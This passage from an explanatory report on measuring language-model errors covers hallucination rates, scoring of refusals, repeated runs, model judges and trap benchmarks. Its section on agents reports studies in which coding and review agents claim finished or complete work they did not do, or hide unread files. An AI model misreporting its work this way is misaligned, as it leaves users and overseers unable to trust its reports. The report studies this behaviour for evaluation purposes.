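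A second method, FaithJudge, gives a model judge annotated summaries as examples. *EMNLP 2025 FaithJudge Poster* (2025) reports the share of summaries containing something the source doesn't support, which ranges from 6.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 20.7% for Qwen2.5-72B, a 2024 model. The two lists use different detectors, so their rates can't be compared directly. For 2025 models, they roughly agree on the scale of the problem, with rates between 3% and 17%.

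Some of these summaries may contain no falsehoods, because a check against the source alone also counts true additions as hallucinations. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026) allowed for true additions and found that summaries by people scored higher on factuality than those by models, by average margins of 0.04 to 0.13. People more often added context on purpose, while models more often made something up. Vectara's prompt forbids outside knowledge, so even a true addition is a miss under that prompt.

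Numbers copied from a source need a separate check. For *Faithful by Design* (2026), one annotator scored 51 pairs of model-written summaries of clinical trials from 1 to 3, where 3 meant fully faithful. The average was 1.55 for avoiding unsupported claims and 2.29 for factual accuracy, and numerical results were often imprecise or wrong. These averages are rough because they reflect one person's judgment. A program can quickly find miscopied numbers by listing every number in a summary that doesn't appear in the source, but it will also flag legitimate rounding and miss correct numbers attached to the wrong group of patients.

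People who rate a summary as a whole can overlook a single bad sentence. *Averaging Bias* (2026) examines summaries that people had labeled faithful even though five model judges had all flagged at least one sentence. A review of these cases suggested that the model judges were right more often than the disagreement implied. It is therefore better to have annotators mark each sentence and to count a summary as faithful only if every sentence passes.

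### Agents that report unfinished work as finished

An *agent* is a model that uses tools to carry out a task in many steps, such as editing files and running commands. It can miss a requirement at any step and still report at the end that the work is complete.

In *Blind Spots* (October 2026), Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary examined failures on terminal tasks, in which an agent types commands to do things such as configure a server. They ran two small models and one much larger open model, GLM-5.2, and had GPT-5 classify a sample of the failed attempts. For all three models, the most frequent problems were repeating steps, disobeying the task specification (contradicting an explicit directive in the task) and weak verification (checking the work, but not the properties that had to hold for it to be correct).

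The study covers only failed attempts, so it doesn't show how often agents disobey a specification overall. The small models had all three problems more often than GLM-5.2.

Suvarna and colleagues also tested whether models can recognize success. For each of 100 tasks, they collected 32 attempts by the small model Qwen3.5-9B and had each model choose the attempt most likely to have succeeded. Choosing at random would give a correct solution 42% of the time, and a perfect judge would find one 85% of the time. Qwen3.5-9B chose correctly 54% of the time and GLM-5.2 did so 65% of the time. On a task from a harder set, Qwen3.5-9B rated 31 of its 32 attempts as successful when only one was. Asking an agent to check its own work can therefore help, but it will miss many failures.

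The same problems occur in ordinary use. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 20,574 real sessions between developers and coding agents and identified 16,118 episodes in which a developer objected to something the agent had done. The agent had violated an explicit constraint in 38.3% of the episodes and misreported its own work in 22.6%. For example, one agent was asked to change a single database column and turned the request into a full migration. Objections became less common over time, but these two problems made up a growing share of them. The figures exclude errors that developers didn't notice or fixed without objecting.

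Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, asked agents to review every file in a folder, then checked the record of each agent's actions to see which files it had opened. The test was lenient, because a file counted as read if a single line unique to it had appeared in the agent's context. Twelve models each did up to five review tasks, with 20 runs per task. In 67.9% of the 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file entirely unread.

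An agent could still have told the user about the gap. In 80.4% of the incomplete runs it didn't, and it either claimed a complete review or left the gap unmentioned. The models differed in how they misled the user:

| Model | Runs with every file read | Incomplete runs claiming a full review | Incomplete runs not mentioning the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 47% | 73.6% | 1.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 41% | 57.6% | 37.3% |
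| Claude Opus 5 | 39% | 59.0% | 0% |
| Grok 4.6 | 18% | 9.8% | 65.9% |

Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed 58.2% of the defects the researchers had planted in the files, compared with 32.4% for agents that had read something in every file. Requiring the agents to delegate parts of the review to other agents increased the number of complete reviews. But at least 83% of the incomplete reviews were still misleading for each of the six models in that experiment.

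The rates are probably higher than they would be in everyday tasks. Smyth and colleagues made the folders large and complicated because simpler ones didn't reliably produce the behavior, and they developed the tasks mostly by trying them on Claude Opus. The finding that agents often hide an incomplete review is more reliable than any particular percentage.

A review that skipped a file may look exactly like a complete one, unlike a report with a missing warranty period. A tester can detect the skipped file only by checking the review against the record of what the agent did.

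In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) checked 435 reports from real coding sessions and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 of them (37.2%). They also classified 339 claims that agents had withdrawn after users challenged them. The largest group, about a third, overstated how complete the work was.

In one case, the user wanted changes added to a particular pull request (a proposed set of changes to a shared program). The agent merged the changes, passed 225 tests, sent the result to the wrong place and reported "Done." In another, the user wanted a text field replaced by a dropdown menu. The agent changed one form and reported "All changes are in place," but the controls for adding and editing entries on the same page still had text fields. Both agents' tests or builds had passed, but they didn't cover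 the requirement the agent had missed.

Agents' admissions of failure seem to be much more trustworthy than their claims of success. *AgentSWE* (2026) compares agents' final reports with records of their work. The records contradicted nine reports, and in all nine the agent had claimed completion. They contradicted none of the 21 reports in which agents admitted partial work or failure. The numbers are small, but a tester with little time should probably check claims of completion first.

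Research tasks need the same kind of checking. A user might ask an agent to find a company that meets four conditions, and the agent may choose a company after checking only three. *SearchAtlas* (2026) measures the share of conditions that the agent's supporting searches addressed. An answer with a low share may still be correct, but calculating the share shows which conditions someone still has to check.

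### Where the checks go wrong

An answer can satisfy every formal check and still be useless. One of IFEval's published prompts asks who built the first artificial ice rink, with the name, location and year, in fewer than 487 words. An answer with the wrong name and year would pass, since the program doesn't check facts. In LIFT-Bench, by contrast, most of the score depends on content, so a well-formatted document with nothing meaningful in it scores close to zero. Artificial Analysis is stricter in its version of a legal benchmark from the company Harvey, giving no credit to a document that contains a material hallucination, even if it meets every criterion.

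Training a model on formal checks can make this worse. Pyatkin and colleagues rewarded a small model for meeting checkable instructions, which raised its IFEval score from 81.1 to 92.2 but lowered its score on AlpacaEval, a test of general answer quality, from 33.5 to 21.3. They give the example of a request for a tiramisu recipe in which no word appears twice, where models trained this way tend to put the rule ahead of the recipe and many other models do the opposite. When a developer reports a large gain in instruction following, there is reason to check whether the answers have become worse.

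A check can also require too much evidence. Yang and colleagues built a detector that compares an agent's report with the record of its work. It flagged an agent's claim that an installation command had created a file, because the agent hadn't looked for the file afterward. The human annotators had accepted the claim because the command normally creates that file.

Ambiguous requests are the hardest cases to score. In Tang and colleagues' data, the agent misread what the developer wanted in 27% of the episodes, and in 44% of those the request had left out something important. One developer asked for pagination, meaning buttons for moving between pages, but got a page that kept loading more items as the user scrolled. Scoring this as disobedience would blame the agent for a gap in the request. It is often hard to tell whether an agent disobeyed or the request was unclear. When two researchers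 independently labeled the causes of 100 episodes, they gave exactly the same labels only 65% of the time.

Even a word limit can be ambiguous, because the user may or may not have meant the 800 words to include the table. Two people should therefore write the checklist separately, using only the request, before anyone reads an answer. Where their lists differ, the tester can rewrite the request to remove the ambiguity. If the request comes from a real user and can't be changed, the tester should accept any reasonable reading and count the item separately from clear misses.

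## Scoring wrong answers, refusals and repeated runs

A tester can use a checklist to decide whether one answer is right, but has to turn hundreds of marked answers into a few numbers to describe a model. Those numbers depend on how the tester counts refusals, how hard people find the questions, and how many times the model answers each one.

### Three outcomes instead of two

Most benchmarks mark an answer right or wrong and give a refusal the same zero as a wrong answer, even though a refusal doesn't mislead the user.

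Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024), in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, therefore sort answers into three groups: correct, avoidant and incorrect. (This is a different team from the one that wrote IFEval.) Avoidance covers refusals, hedging, explanations of why the model won't answer, and text that isn't an answer at all. They then calculate how often the model was wrong when it wasn't correct:

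incorrect / (avoidant + incorrect)

They call this "ultracrepidarianism", after an old word for giving opinions on matters one knows nothing about. A plainer name is the *conditional error rate*. Here it is for two invented models that each answer 100 questions:

| | Correct | Wrong | Declined | Accuracy | Conditional error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 70 | 24 | 6 | 70% | 24/30 = 80% |
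| Model B | 60 | 8 | 32 | 60% | 8/40 = 20% |

A leaderboard sorted by accuracy puts Model A first, although it gave three times as many wrong answers as Model B. Which model is better depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. If a correct answer earns one point, a refusal earns nothing, and a wrong answer loses *k* points, Model A scores 70 − 24*k* and Model B scores 60 − 8*k*. The scores are equal when *k* is 0.625, so Model B is better whenever a wrong answer does more than five-eighths as much harm as a right answer does good.

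The conditional error rate can mislead too. A model with 98 correct answers and 2 wrong ones has a rate of 100%, while a model with 10 correct answers, 9 wrong ones and 81 refusals has a rate of 10%, though hardly anyone would prefer the second model. The problem matters a lot for easy questions, because a strong model gets nearly all of them right, which leaves only a few answers for calculating the rate. If only three answers out of 100 aren't correct, the rate can only be 0%, 33%, 67% or 100%. The tester should publish the numbers of correct answers, wrong answers and refusals so that readers can calculate whichever rate they want.

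Hedged answers are hard to classify. Suppose the model recommends walking but adds that the user should check whether the car needs to be there. Zhou and colleagues list hedging as a kind of avoidance, but under the rules for AA-Omniscience, a test described below, only responses that give no answer count as "not attempted". It seems best to classify a response by what the user would do after reading it. Here the user would still walk, so the response is wrong. Testers should write down whichever rule they choose before marking starts.

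A tester may also want to know whether the model was right to decline. *Don't Hallucinate, Abstain* (2024) measures this with abstain accuracy, the share of all questions that the model either answered correctly or declined and would have got wrong. The tester can estimate the second group by asking the declined questions again and insisting on an answer. If Model B then gets only 2 of its 32 right, its abstain accuracy is (60 + 30)/100, or 90%. If it gets 25 right, the figure falls to 67%, and most of its refusals were unnecessary. On easy questions nearly every refusal is unnecessary, except when the user's plan can't work and the model should decline.

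### The AA-Omniscience figures

The best-known current figures of this kind come from AA-Omniscience, a test by the firm Artificial Analysis. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes the original version as 6,000 factual questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software. The model works without search or other tools. It is instructed to answer only if confident and told that declining is better than being wrong.

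The published "hallucination rate" is a conditional error rate, except that its denominator also includes partly correct answers. Jackson and colleagues use this fourth outcome for answers that are accurate but not detailed enough, such as "25" when the right figure is 24.8. These answers lower the rate because they are not counted in the numerator.

The table gives rates that Artificial Analysis published in October and November 2026:

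| Model and effort setting | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (max) | 59% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (max) | 55% |
| GPT-6 Astra (max) | 50% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (max) | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high) | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4% |

The first two rows are from *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) and the rest are from *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026), both by Artificial Analysis.

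GPT-6.2 Astra's rate of 59% means that when it didn't get a question fully right, it gave a wrong answer 59% of the time, not that 59% of all its answers were wrong. Gemini 4 Carbon got 58% of the questions right and gave wrong answers to 11% of the remaining 42%, or a little under 5% of the whole test.

The same calculation for Claude Opus 5.5 takes an extra step. Artificial Analysis also publishes a net score, the percentage correct minus the percentage wrong, and Opus 5.5 scored 48. Half of the questions it didn't get right were answered wrongly, so if *c* is the share it got right, *c* − 0.5(1 − *c*) = 0.48. This gives about 65% right and 17% wrong. Opus 5.5 answered more questions correctly than Gemini 4 Carbon but gave nearly four times as many wrong answers, a contrast similar to the one between Models A and B.

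The rate also depends on the settings. On a later Artificial Analysis leaderboard, Gemini 4 Carbon has a rate of 4% at medium effort. The next-lowest rate after the two Geminis is 8%, for LFM3-1.7B, a very small model. A model can evidently get a low rate without knowing much, as long as it declines to answer when it should.

AA-Omniscience doesn't measure simple-feature errors. Jackson and colleagues chose questions that only an expert could answer, such as the heating value of coal coke to one decimal place, so the rate shows what a model does when it lacks an obscure fact. A model with a rate of 4% could well still recommend walking to the car wash, because that mistake doesn't come from lacking a fact.

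### What a wrong answer should cost

Models may guess partly because of how people grade them. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) compares a language model to a student taking an exam that gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank. A student with a 20% chance of being right gains 0.2 points on average by guessing and nothing by leaving a blank. Guessing raises the expected score whenever the chance of being right is above zero, so training a model to do well on such tests trains it to guess.

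Their remedy is to subtract points for wrong answers and to tell the model how many. The tester picks a confidence threshold *t* and adds an instruction to answer only when more than *t* confident. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*). If the model has a chance *p* of being right, its expected score for answering is

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*) = (*p* − *t*)/(1 − *t*).

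This is positive exactly when *p* is greater than *t*, so a model maximizes its expected score by answering when its chance of being right is above the threshold and declining when it is below. A threshold of 0.5 gives a penalty of 1, and 0.9 gives a penalty of 9. For 0.75, the paper prints a penalty of 2, but the formula gives 3. The AA-Omniscience net score uses a penalty of 1, so answering raises the expected score when the chance of being right is above 50%.

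Unless the threshold is stated, neither Model A nor Model B is simply better, because each suits a different penalty. Stating it lets a single model do well at every setting by answering more questions when *t* is 0.5 and fewer when it is 0.9. A tester can check for this by asking the same questions under several thresholds and comparing the three counts.

Kalai and colleagues examined ten well-known benchmarks and found that nine, including IFEval, give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a model to score answers on a ten-point scale, but "I don't know" may still score lower than a fair answer that contains a hallucination. They argue that adding one more hallucination test won't change much while all the others reward guessing.

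Version 5.0 of Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index now gives accuracy on AA-Omniscience a weight of 10% and avoiding hallucination a weight of 5%, according to a breakdown by Sebastian Raschka, who writes about machine learning. If the index is a plain weighted average, cutting a model's hallucination rate from 59% to 11% would add about 2.4 points to its score. That is enough to change the order near the top, where Gemini 4 Carbon scores 60 and Claude Opus 5.5 scores 59.

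The argument about incentives is convincing only for models that are unsure. Some simple-feature errors look like guesses. In May 2025, Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK" and told it to answer only if it knew. The correct answer is 1, but in ten trials the model varied between 2 and 3 and never declined to answer. A model that recommends walking every time it is asked shows no such sign of doubt, and a penalty for wrong answers would probably not change its answer.

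### Relating errors to human difficulty

Two models can make the same number of errors and be very different to work with. Suppose a tester sorts 300 questions by how many people got each one right, and two models each miss 40:

| People who answered correctly | Questions | Missed by Model X | Missed by Model Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% or more | 100 | 1 | 13 |
| 70% to 94% | 100 | 9 | 13 |
| Under 70% | 100 | 30 | 14 |

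Model X has high *difficulty concordance*, meaning that its errors fall mostly on questions people find hard. Its users can therefore rely on it for easy questions and check its answers to hard ones. Model Y's errors are spread evenly, so its users can't use difficulty to decide which answers to check. Only the top row is relevant to simple-feature errors, and the two models differ there by a factor of 13.

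The largest study of this question is by Zhou and colleagues in *Nature*. Its results are historical, since the newest of its 32 models date from 2023. It tested ten GPT models from OpenAI (from the smallest GPT-3 to GPT-4), ten LLaMA models from Meta, and twelve BLOOM models from the open project BigScience.

Each model did five kinds of task:

- adding numbers of 1 to 100 digits
- unscrambling anagrams of 3 to 20 letters
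- naming the largest city within a given distance of another city
- answering multiple-choice science questions, from basic to graduate level
- transforming information, such as shortening the talks in a conference schedule and moving the later items up

The team asked every question in 15 different wordings, with the temperature at zero. This produced about 4.2 million answers.

To put the tasks on one scale of difficulty, Zhou and colleagues looked for a measurable feature of each question that correlated with how hard people expected the question to be. For addition, they used the number of carried digits, and for anagrams, the number of letters. They then used a study with online participants to convert these features into a score from 0 to 100, which estimates the percentage of people who would fail. Adding 24,427 and 7,120 scores about 35, while unscrambling "efe" scores 18 and "ngiotuq"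 scores 50.

These scores come from fitting a smooth curve to people's predictions, so small differences between scores don't mean much. But predictions suit the purpose, because people decide which tasks to give a model by how hard the tasks look.

The models made more errors on questions that people find harder, but they also made errors at almost every level of difficulty. The main exception was GPT-4 on easy to medium science questions. No LLaMA model reached 60% correct at the easiest level of any task, after adjusting for lucky guesses on the science questions. GPT-4 improved on its predecessor, GPT-3.5-turbo, mainly on medium and hard questions, with no clear gain on easy ones.

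The "easiest level" was harder in some tasks than in others. All three of the paper's example city questions score above 90 for difficulty. Most people couldn't name the largest city within 98 km of Altea, so a wrong answer to such a question doesn't show that a model missed something simple. Failing a three-letter anagram comes closer to showing that, and the GPT models' errors on easy anagrams are among the clearest in the study.

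The second main finding is that wrong answers replaced many of the avoidant ones. The early GPT-3 models often avoided a question, while GPT-4 almost never did. Avoidance also didn't rise much with difficulty, though it should have if models declined the questions they couldn't handle.

It is tempting to read this as models losing their caution, but much of the early avoidance wasn't caution. The early models had no training in following instructions, and they often continued the text with something that wasn't an answer. Zhou and colleagues count that as avoidance, and a user does at least notice it. When the later models avoided a question, they more often said that they didn't know, which the team calls a positive trend. What got worse is that a failure became harder to spot. (The same paper tests whether people can spot these failures.)

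Changing the wording of a question affected later models less than early ones, though the improvement was uneven. The paper's introduction describes a model that failed at "Add 3913 and 92" but answered "3913 + 92 =" correctly. Results from a test that uses only one wording may therefore reflect that wording rather than the model's ability.

One objection is that none of the 32 models had a reasoning mode. Science Media Centre Spain's *Worsens the reliability of large language models, such as generative AI* (2024) collected reactions from four Spanish academics when the paper appeared. Andreas Kaltenbrunner of the Open University of Catalonia thought OpenAI's new o1 model might reduce some of the problems, and doubted that many people use chatbots for anagrams or sums. Pablo Haya Coll of the Autonomous University of Madrid tried some of the paper's examples in o1-preview and saw a significant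 improvement where GPT-4 had failed. This was an informal check by one person, but it fits later results. Kalai and colleagues likewise mention that reasoning models count letters correctly.

More recent tests address parts of Zhou and colleagues' result but don't repeat their design. The best models now miss only 2% to 4% of the questions in Humanity's First Exam, so errors on easy questions have become much rarer but haven't disappeared. That exam has no scale of human difficulty, however, so it can't show whether the remaining errors cluster on its harder items. Avoidance rates on AA-Omniscience range from 4% to 59% among leading models of late 2026. Zhou and colleagues saw avoidance decline overall from GPT-3 to GPT-4, with a small rise in GPT-3.5-turbo, but that decline clearly doesn't hold generally. However, AA-Omniscience tells models to decline when unsure, which Zhou and colleagues'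 prompts did not.

### Asking the same question again

In the car wash test, a single run overstated how many models answer reliably. Wunderlich asked 53 models to choose between "drive" and "walk", with space to give reasons. On the first run, 11 models correctly chose to drive. Wunderlich then ran each model ten more times, and only five were right every time: Grok-4, Claude Opus 4.6 and three of Google's Gemini models (3 Pro, 3 Flash and 2.0 Flash Lite). Another 33 were wrong every time, and 15 gave both answers. Newer models have since replaced most of these, so the ranking is out of date.

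Average accuracy barely changed with repetition, although Wunderlich writes that the results "got worse". The models gave 11 correct answers out of 53 (20.8%) in the first round and 106 out of 530 (20.0%) in the ten later rounds. One run per model was enough to estimate the group's average, because luck cancels out over 53 models, but it was a poor guide to any particular model. Perplexity's Sonar passed the first run and then failed all ten later ones, while GLM-4.7 failed the first and then passed six of the ten.

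Sonar also gave a bad reason for its one correct answer. It argued that walking burns calories, that producing food takes energy, and that driving therefore pollutes less. In the later runs it wrote much the same essay but concluded that the user should walk. A tester who marks only the final choice would count the first answer as a success. A forced choice also prevents the model from avoiding the question, so a tester who uses one should at least read the reasons.

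*Accuracy* and *consistency* describe repeated runs in different ways. Suppose a model answers three questions ten times each and gets them right 10, 7 and 0 times, respectively.

- Accuracy is the share of all runs that end in a correct answer: 17/30, or about 57%.
- Consistency is the share of questions answered correctly in every run: 1/3, or about 33%.

Accuracy is the chance that a user with a random question from the set gets a right answer on one try. Consistency is closer to what a business needs if it will send the same request thousands of times. The second and third questions both fail the consistency standard, but the model can evidently answer the second and sometimes doesn't, while it may be unable to answer the third at all. A table of results per question shows this difference.

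Consistency falls as the number of runs rises, even if the model stays the same. If a model has a 98% chance of answering a question correctly each time, it answers correctly on all of three runs 94% of the time, all of ten runs 82% of the time, and all of a hundred runs 13% of the time. A consistency figure over three runs, as in *BrainBench*, therefore can't be compared with one over ten.

Some testers also define consistency differently. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, counts a chatbot as consistent if it gives materially the same answer over time and in response to different wordings. By that definition, a model that always recommends walking is perfectly consistent. Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* describes ten weeks of asking chatbots the same questions every day. People marked the answers to 22 of the questions. Many answers were reliable, but there were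 a handful of clear consistency failures, including a model that stopped giving a coherent answer altogether. Spreading the runs over weeks, rather than making ten calls in a minute, also catches changes that a company makes to its product.

### Runs that produce nothing

Researchers who run longer tasks repeatedly must also decide how to score runs that produce no usable answer. Zhang, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond accuracy*, gave twelve chatbots a routine office task, which was to read a 60-question medical exam and list eight details of each question, such as its type, score and chapter. Each chatbot did the task three times through its ordinary website. Two teachers had written the answer key independently and then settled their differences.

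When the team counted only completed runs, the median chatbot got all eight details right for 99.2% of the exam questions. When they counted failed runs as zero, the median was 66.7%. Gemini 3.5 Flash made no errors when it completed a run, but it completed only one run in three because it otherwise replied that it couldn't do the task.

A reader who sees only the first figure would think nearly all of these tools were ready for use. The second figure is also misleading, because it scores different events as the same zero. An open refusal is avoidance. A timeout is a fault of the service, and the user knows at once that something went wrong. Qwen 3.7's output was worse than either, because in every run it listed about five of the 60 questions and stopped as if it had finished. This is a clear simple-feature error. A tester should record these three outcomes separately and let readers combine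 them.

A single-run test can reveal that a model is unreliable, because the one run may be the one that fails. A tester who ran Gemini 3.5 Flash once would have had about a two-in-three chance of seeing the failure. Zhang and colleagues are therefore not quite right to claim that a single-run test measures only the accuracy of completed runs, and so would have ranked the unreliable models among the best. The main problem with a single run is that its result depends on chance. Three runs are also too few to estimate a failure rate precisely, since one failure in three is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 1% to 91%.

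### What a perfect record proves

A model that gives 100 correct answers in a row may still have a true error rate of about 3%. At that rate, the chance of 100 correct answers in a row is 0.97¹⁰⁰, or a little under 5%, which is too high to rule that rate out.

When a model makes no errors in *n* runs, the usual convention is to find the highest error rate *e* that would still produce that result at least 5% of the time. Solving (1 − *e*)ⁿ = 0.05 gives this rate, which is 2.95% for 100 runs and can be approximated as 3/*n*. Claiming an error rate below 1% therefore takes about 300 runs without an error, and claiming one below 0.1% takes about 3,000.

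A small number of runs leaves the true rate very uncertain. GPT-5 answered "drive" in seven of ten runs of the car wash test, which is compatible with a true rate from 35% to 93%. Even ten out of ten would only put the true rate above about 74%, by the same convention as before.

This makes Wunderlich's comparison with people less reliable than it looks. Of the people asked, 71.5% chose to drive. Seven models scored higher than that and 46 scored lower. (The article says 48 of the 53 were lower, but its own scores give 46.) The 33 models that were never right are clearly below the human figure, but the two that were right eight times out of ten could easily be above or below it.

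The 71.5% comes from 10,000 people who each answered once, while GPT-5's 70% comes from one model that answered ten times. Most people would probably give the same answer if asked again, so the human figure mainly reflects differences between people. The similar percentages therefore don't show that GPT-5 was as reliable as an average person, who may well get the question right every time.

Another trap is to treat repeated runs as if they were new questions. Suppose a tester asks 20 questions ten times each and gets 200 answers. If the model is always right on some questions and always wrong on the others, the last nine runs add nothing, and the real sample is 20. In general, *n* questions with *m* runs each are worth about

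*nm* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*r*)

independent answers, where *r* is the correlation between runs of the same question. With *r* at 0.5, the 200 answers are worth about 36. To estimate an overall error rate, a tester with a fixed budget should therefore prefer more questions to more runs. Repeated runs are needed to measure consistency, and five or ten per question will usually separate the questions a model can't do from those it sometimes gets wrong.

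The same caution applies to a perfect record. A hundred correct runs of the car wash question are good evidence that the model can handle that question, but very little evidence that it can handle questions about boats, broken phones or heat pumps. If the model instead answered a hundred different questions correctly, with one run each, the 3% limit would apply to its error rate on questions of that kind, provided the tester chose them fairly.

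When two models answer the same questions, comparing them question by question is better than comparing their totals. Suppose each answers 200 questions once, and they differ on 16. One model is right on 12 of those and the other on 4, so their accuracy differs by four percentage points. But if the models were equally good, a split at least that uneven on the 16 questions would still occur about 8% of the time.

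### Marking by a model judge

All these calculations depend on correct marking. A program can mark short, predictable answers. Zhou and colleagues used simple rules and text patterns to mark all 4.2 million of their answers, and they report high accuracy. Free text is harder to mark, so many testers use a language model as the judge, which adds its own errors to the results.

Jackson and colleagues chose their judge by comparing candidates' marking with human marking. Gemini 2.5 Flash Preview matched the human marking more closely than three other models, including GPT-5, which is generally a stronger model. Each judge is given a reference answer, which makes marking much easier. Without one, a judge has to solve the problem itself, and if it wrongly concludes that walking is the right answer, it will pass every model that gives the same answer. For a question with an unstated condition,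 the tester should include the condition in the judge's instructions.

A model grader can be too lenient even when it has a reference answer. Kalai and colleagues report that four of the ten benchmarks they surveyed use models for grading, and warn that these models may occasionally mark a wrong bluff as correct. The missed errors are likely to include simple-feature errors, because these are fluent by definition.

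The standard way to check a judge is to have people mark a sample of the same answers, but the percentage of agreement is a poor summary. If 95% of the answers are correct, a judge that passes everything agrees with people 95% of the time and catches no errors. The tester needs separate counts of the wrong answers the judge passed and the right answers it failed.

Suppose a judge marks 1,000 answers, passes 950 and fails 50, for an apparent error rate of 5%. People then mark all 50 of the failed answers and a random 200 of the passed ones, without knowing what the judge decided or which model wrote them. They find that 10 of the 50 were in fact correct and that 6 of the 200 were in fact wrong. The estimated number of errors is

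40 + (6/200) × 950 = 68.5,

so the error rate is closer to 7% than to 5%. The 6 in 200 is itself uncertain. Allowing for that, the true figure could be anywhere from about 5% to 10%. A small leak among the passed answers matters because there are so many of them, so that is where most of the human marking should go.

People aren't a perfect standard either, particularly for hedged answers. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) found that human raters marked down words of doubt. It found a similar bias in a *reward model*, a relative of the model judge that scores answers during training according to what people are likely to prefer. The reward model gave plain statements an average score of 4.03 and statements with words of doubt −1.86. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested five reward models and found that expressing uncertainty lowered an answer's score by between 9 and 31 percentage points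 on average. A correction removed nearly all of the effect.

A judge can agree with people because both share a prejudice. To test for this, the tester can add or remove a phrase such as "I'm not certain, but" in some answers that both have marked, and see whether the verdicts change. The verdicts shouldn't change if the answer is correct and still commits to a recommendation. Two people should also mark part of the sample independently, because a judge can't be expected to agree with people more often than people agree with each other.

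## Finding out whether the model lacks the knowledge or fails to use it

When a model recommends walking to the car wash, it may lack the knowledge that the car has to be there, or it may have that knowledge and fail to use it. The remedies differ because supplying more information is most likely to help in the first case. A score doesn't distinguish the two cases, so the tester has to return to individual failures and ask the model further questions.

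### Changing one thing at a time

The basic method is to change the failed prompt in one respect and see whether the answer changes. For the car wash question, a tester could do the following, with a new conversation for every run:

1. Run the original prompt 20 times to see how often it fails.
2. Ask for the missing fact alone: "Can a car wash clean a car that is parked at home?"
3. Remove the distracting detail, here the 50 meters.
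4. Put the detail back and change something else, for example by adding that the car is in the driveway.
5. Change the goal so that the condition no longer applies. If the user only wants to buy a gift card at the car wash, the right answer is to walk.

If the model fails step 1 but answers step 2 correctly, it had the knowledge but didn't use it. (The reworded versions of famous puzzles supported a similar conclusion.) If it fails both steps, it may lack the knowledge, though the tester should try another wording before concluding this.

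If a model answers correctly once the distance is removed from the question, that doesn't show what inside the model caused the earlier mistake. The distance might have led the model to compare travel times, or the shorter question might look less like the walk-or-drive questions in its training data. The answers would look the same in both cases.

Repeated runs matter because a tester who tries enough prompts will eventually get a right answer by luck. If a model answers correctly 5% of the time whatever the wording, trying 20 wordings once each will produce at least one right answer 64% of the time. With 20 runs per prompt, if the original prompt never succeeds, the changed prompt must succeed at least five times for the difference to be significant at the usual 5% level.

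Li and colleagues applied this method to seven open-weight models, which anyone can download and inspect. They varied the distance to the car wash from 10 meters to 100 kilometers and recorded the probabilities each model assigned to "walk" and "drive" as its immediate answer. They did the same for a trip to a coffee shop, which doesn't require a car.

The preference for walking weakened with distance in much the same way for the car wash and the coffee shop, and the car wash only shifted it toward driving. Qwen3.5-27B, for example, began to prefer driving at 1 kilometer for the car wash and at 3 kilometers for the coffee shop. Six of the seven models preferred walking at 100 meters. A model that treated the car's presence as a requirement would prefer driving to the car wash at every distance.

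The seventh, GPT-OSS-120B, preferred driving to the car wash at every distance, but it only weakly preferred walking to any destination. Its odds of choosing to walk to a coffee shop 10 meters away were about 2.5 to 1, compared with more than 400 to 1 for Qwen3.5-27B. Its right answer on the car wash is therefore poor evidence that it took the car into account. These models could not write any reasoning first, so the results may not apply to reasoning mode.

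### Impossible requests hidden among numbers

SaliTrap, a benchmark that Wu and colleagues published in July 2026, is the largest study of unused knowledge. Each of its 1,145 requests hides an impossible premise among numbers that make it look like a calculation problem. In one, the user plans to pay for 280 yuan of supermarket goods with 28 game tokens from an amusement park, mentions a discount, and asks how much change to expect. The right response is that a supermarket won't accept the tokens.

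A model judge gives each response one of five labels:

| Label | What the model does |
|---|---|
| Strict pass | Identifies the problem and declines for a sound reason |
| Refusal | Declines without showing that it understands the problem |
| Hard fail | Carries out the request without raising the problem |
| CoT hijacked | Starts on the calculation and notices the problem only later |
| Sycophantic compliance | Notices the problem early but carries out the request anyway |

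"CoT" stands for chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out. If a model writes that supermarkets don't take game tokens and then calculates the change, it would get the last label.

Claude Opus 4.7 did best of the 12 models, avoiding the trap in 54.8% of cases. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 were between 41% and 46%, and the other eight scored below 30%. MiniMax-M2.7 came last with 8.8%.

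Some models often recognized the trap and complied anyway. GLM-5.1 did this in 44.0% of its responses and Kimi-K2 in 42.4%. Wu and colleagues also state that GLM-5.1 complied 86.2% of the time after recognizing the trap, but this figure leaves out the strict passes, in which the model recognized the trap too. Including them lowers the figure to about 56%. For Claude Opus 4.7, the same correction lowers it from 53.1% to about 17%. (The published hard-fail rates seem to include the hijacked responses, since the shares would otherwise add up to more than 100%.)

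These percentages don't estimate how often models make such errors in ordinary use, because Wu and colleagues kept requests that a model had failed. They tried each candidate request on one of four models: Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5, DeepSeek-R1 or Gemini 2.5 Pro. If the model passed, they had another model rewrite the request to hide the trap better. If it failed, they retested the request five times and kept it only if most of the results matched the original failure. All four models were also among the 12 they later scored. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that they designed the set to expose weaknesses rather than to measure how common those weaknesses are.

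They also collected no data from people for comparison. Many people would spot the game tokens at once, but they might miss a funnel proposed for carrying sand if the request also contained many weights, distances and costs.

Models avoided traps less often in requests that contained more numbers. This fits the idea that numbers distract the model, but those requests may also differ in other ways. A better test would be to delete numbers from a request and see whether the model then avoids the trap more often.

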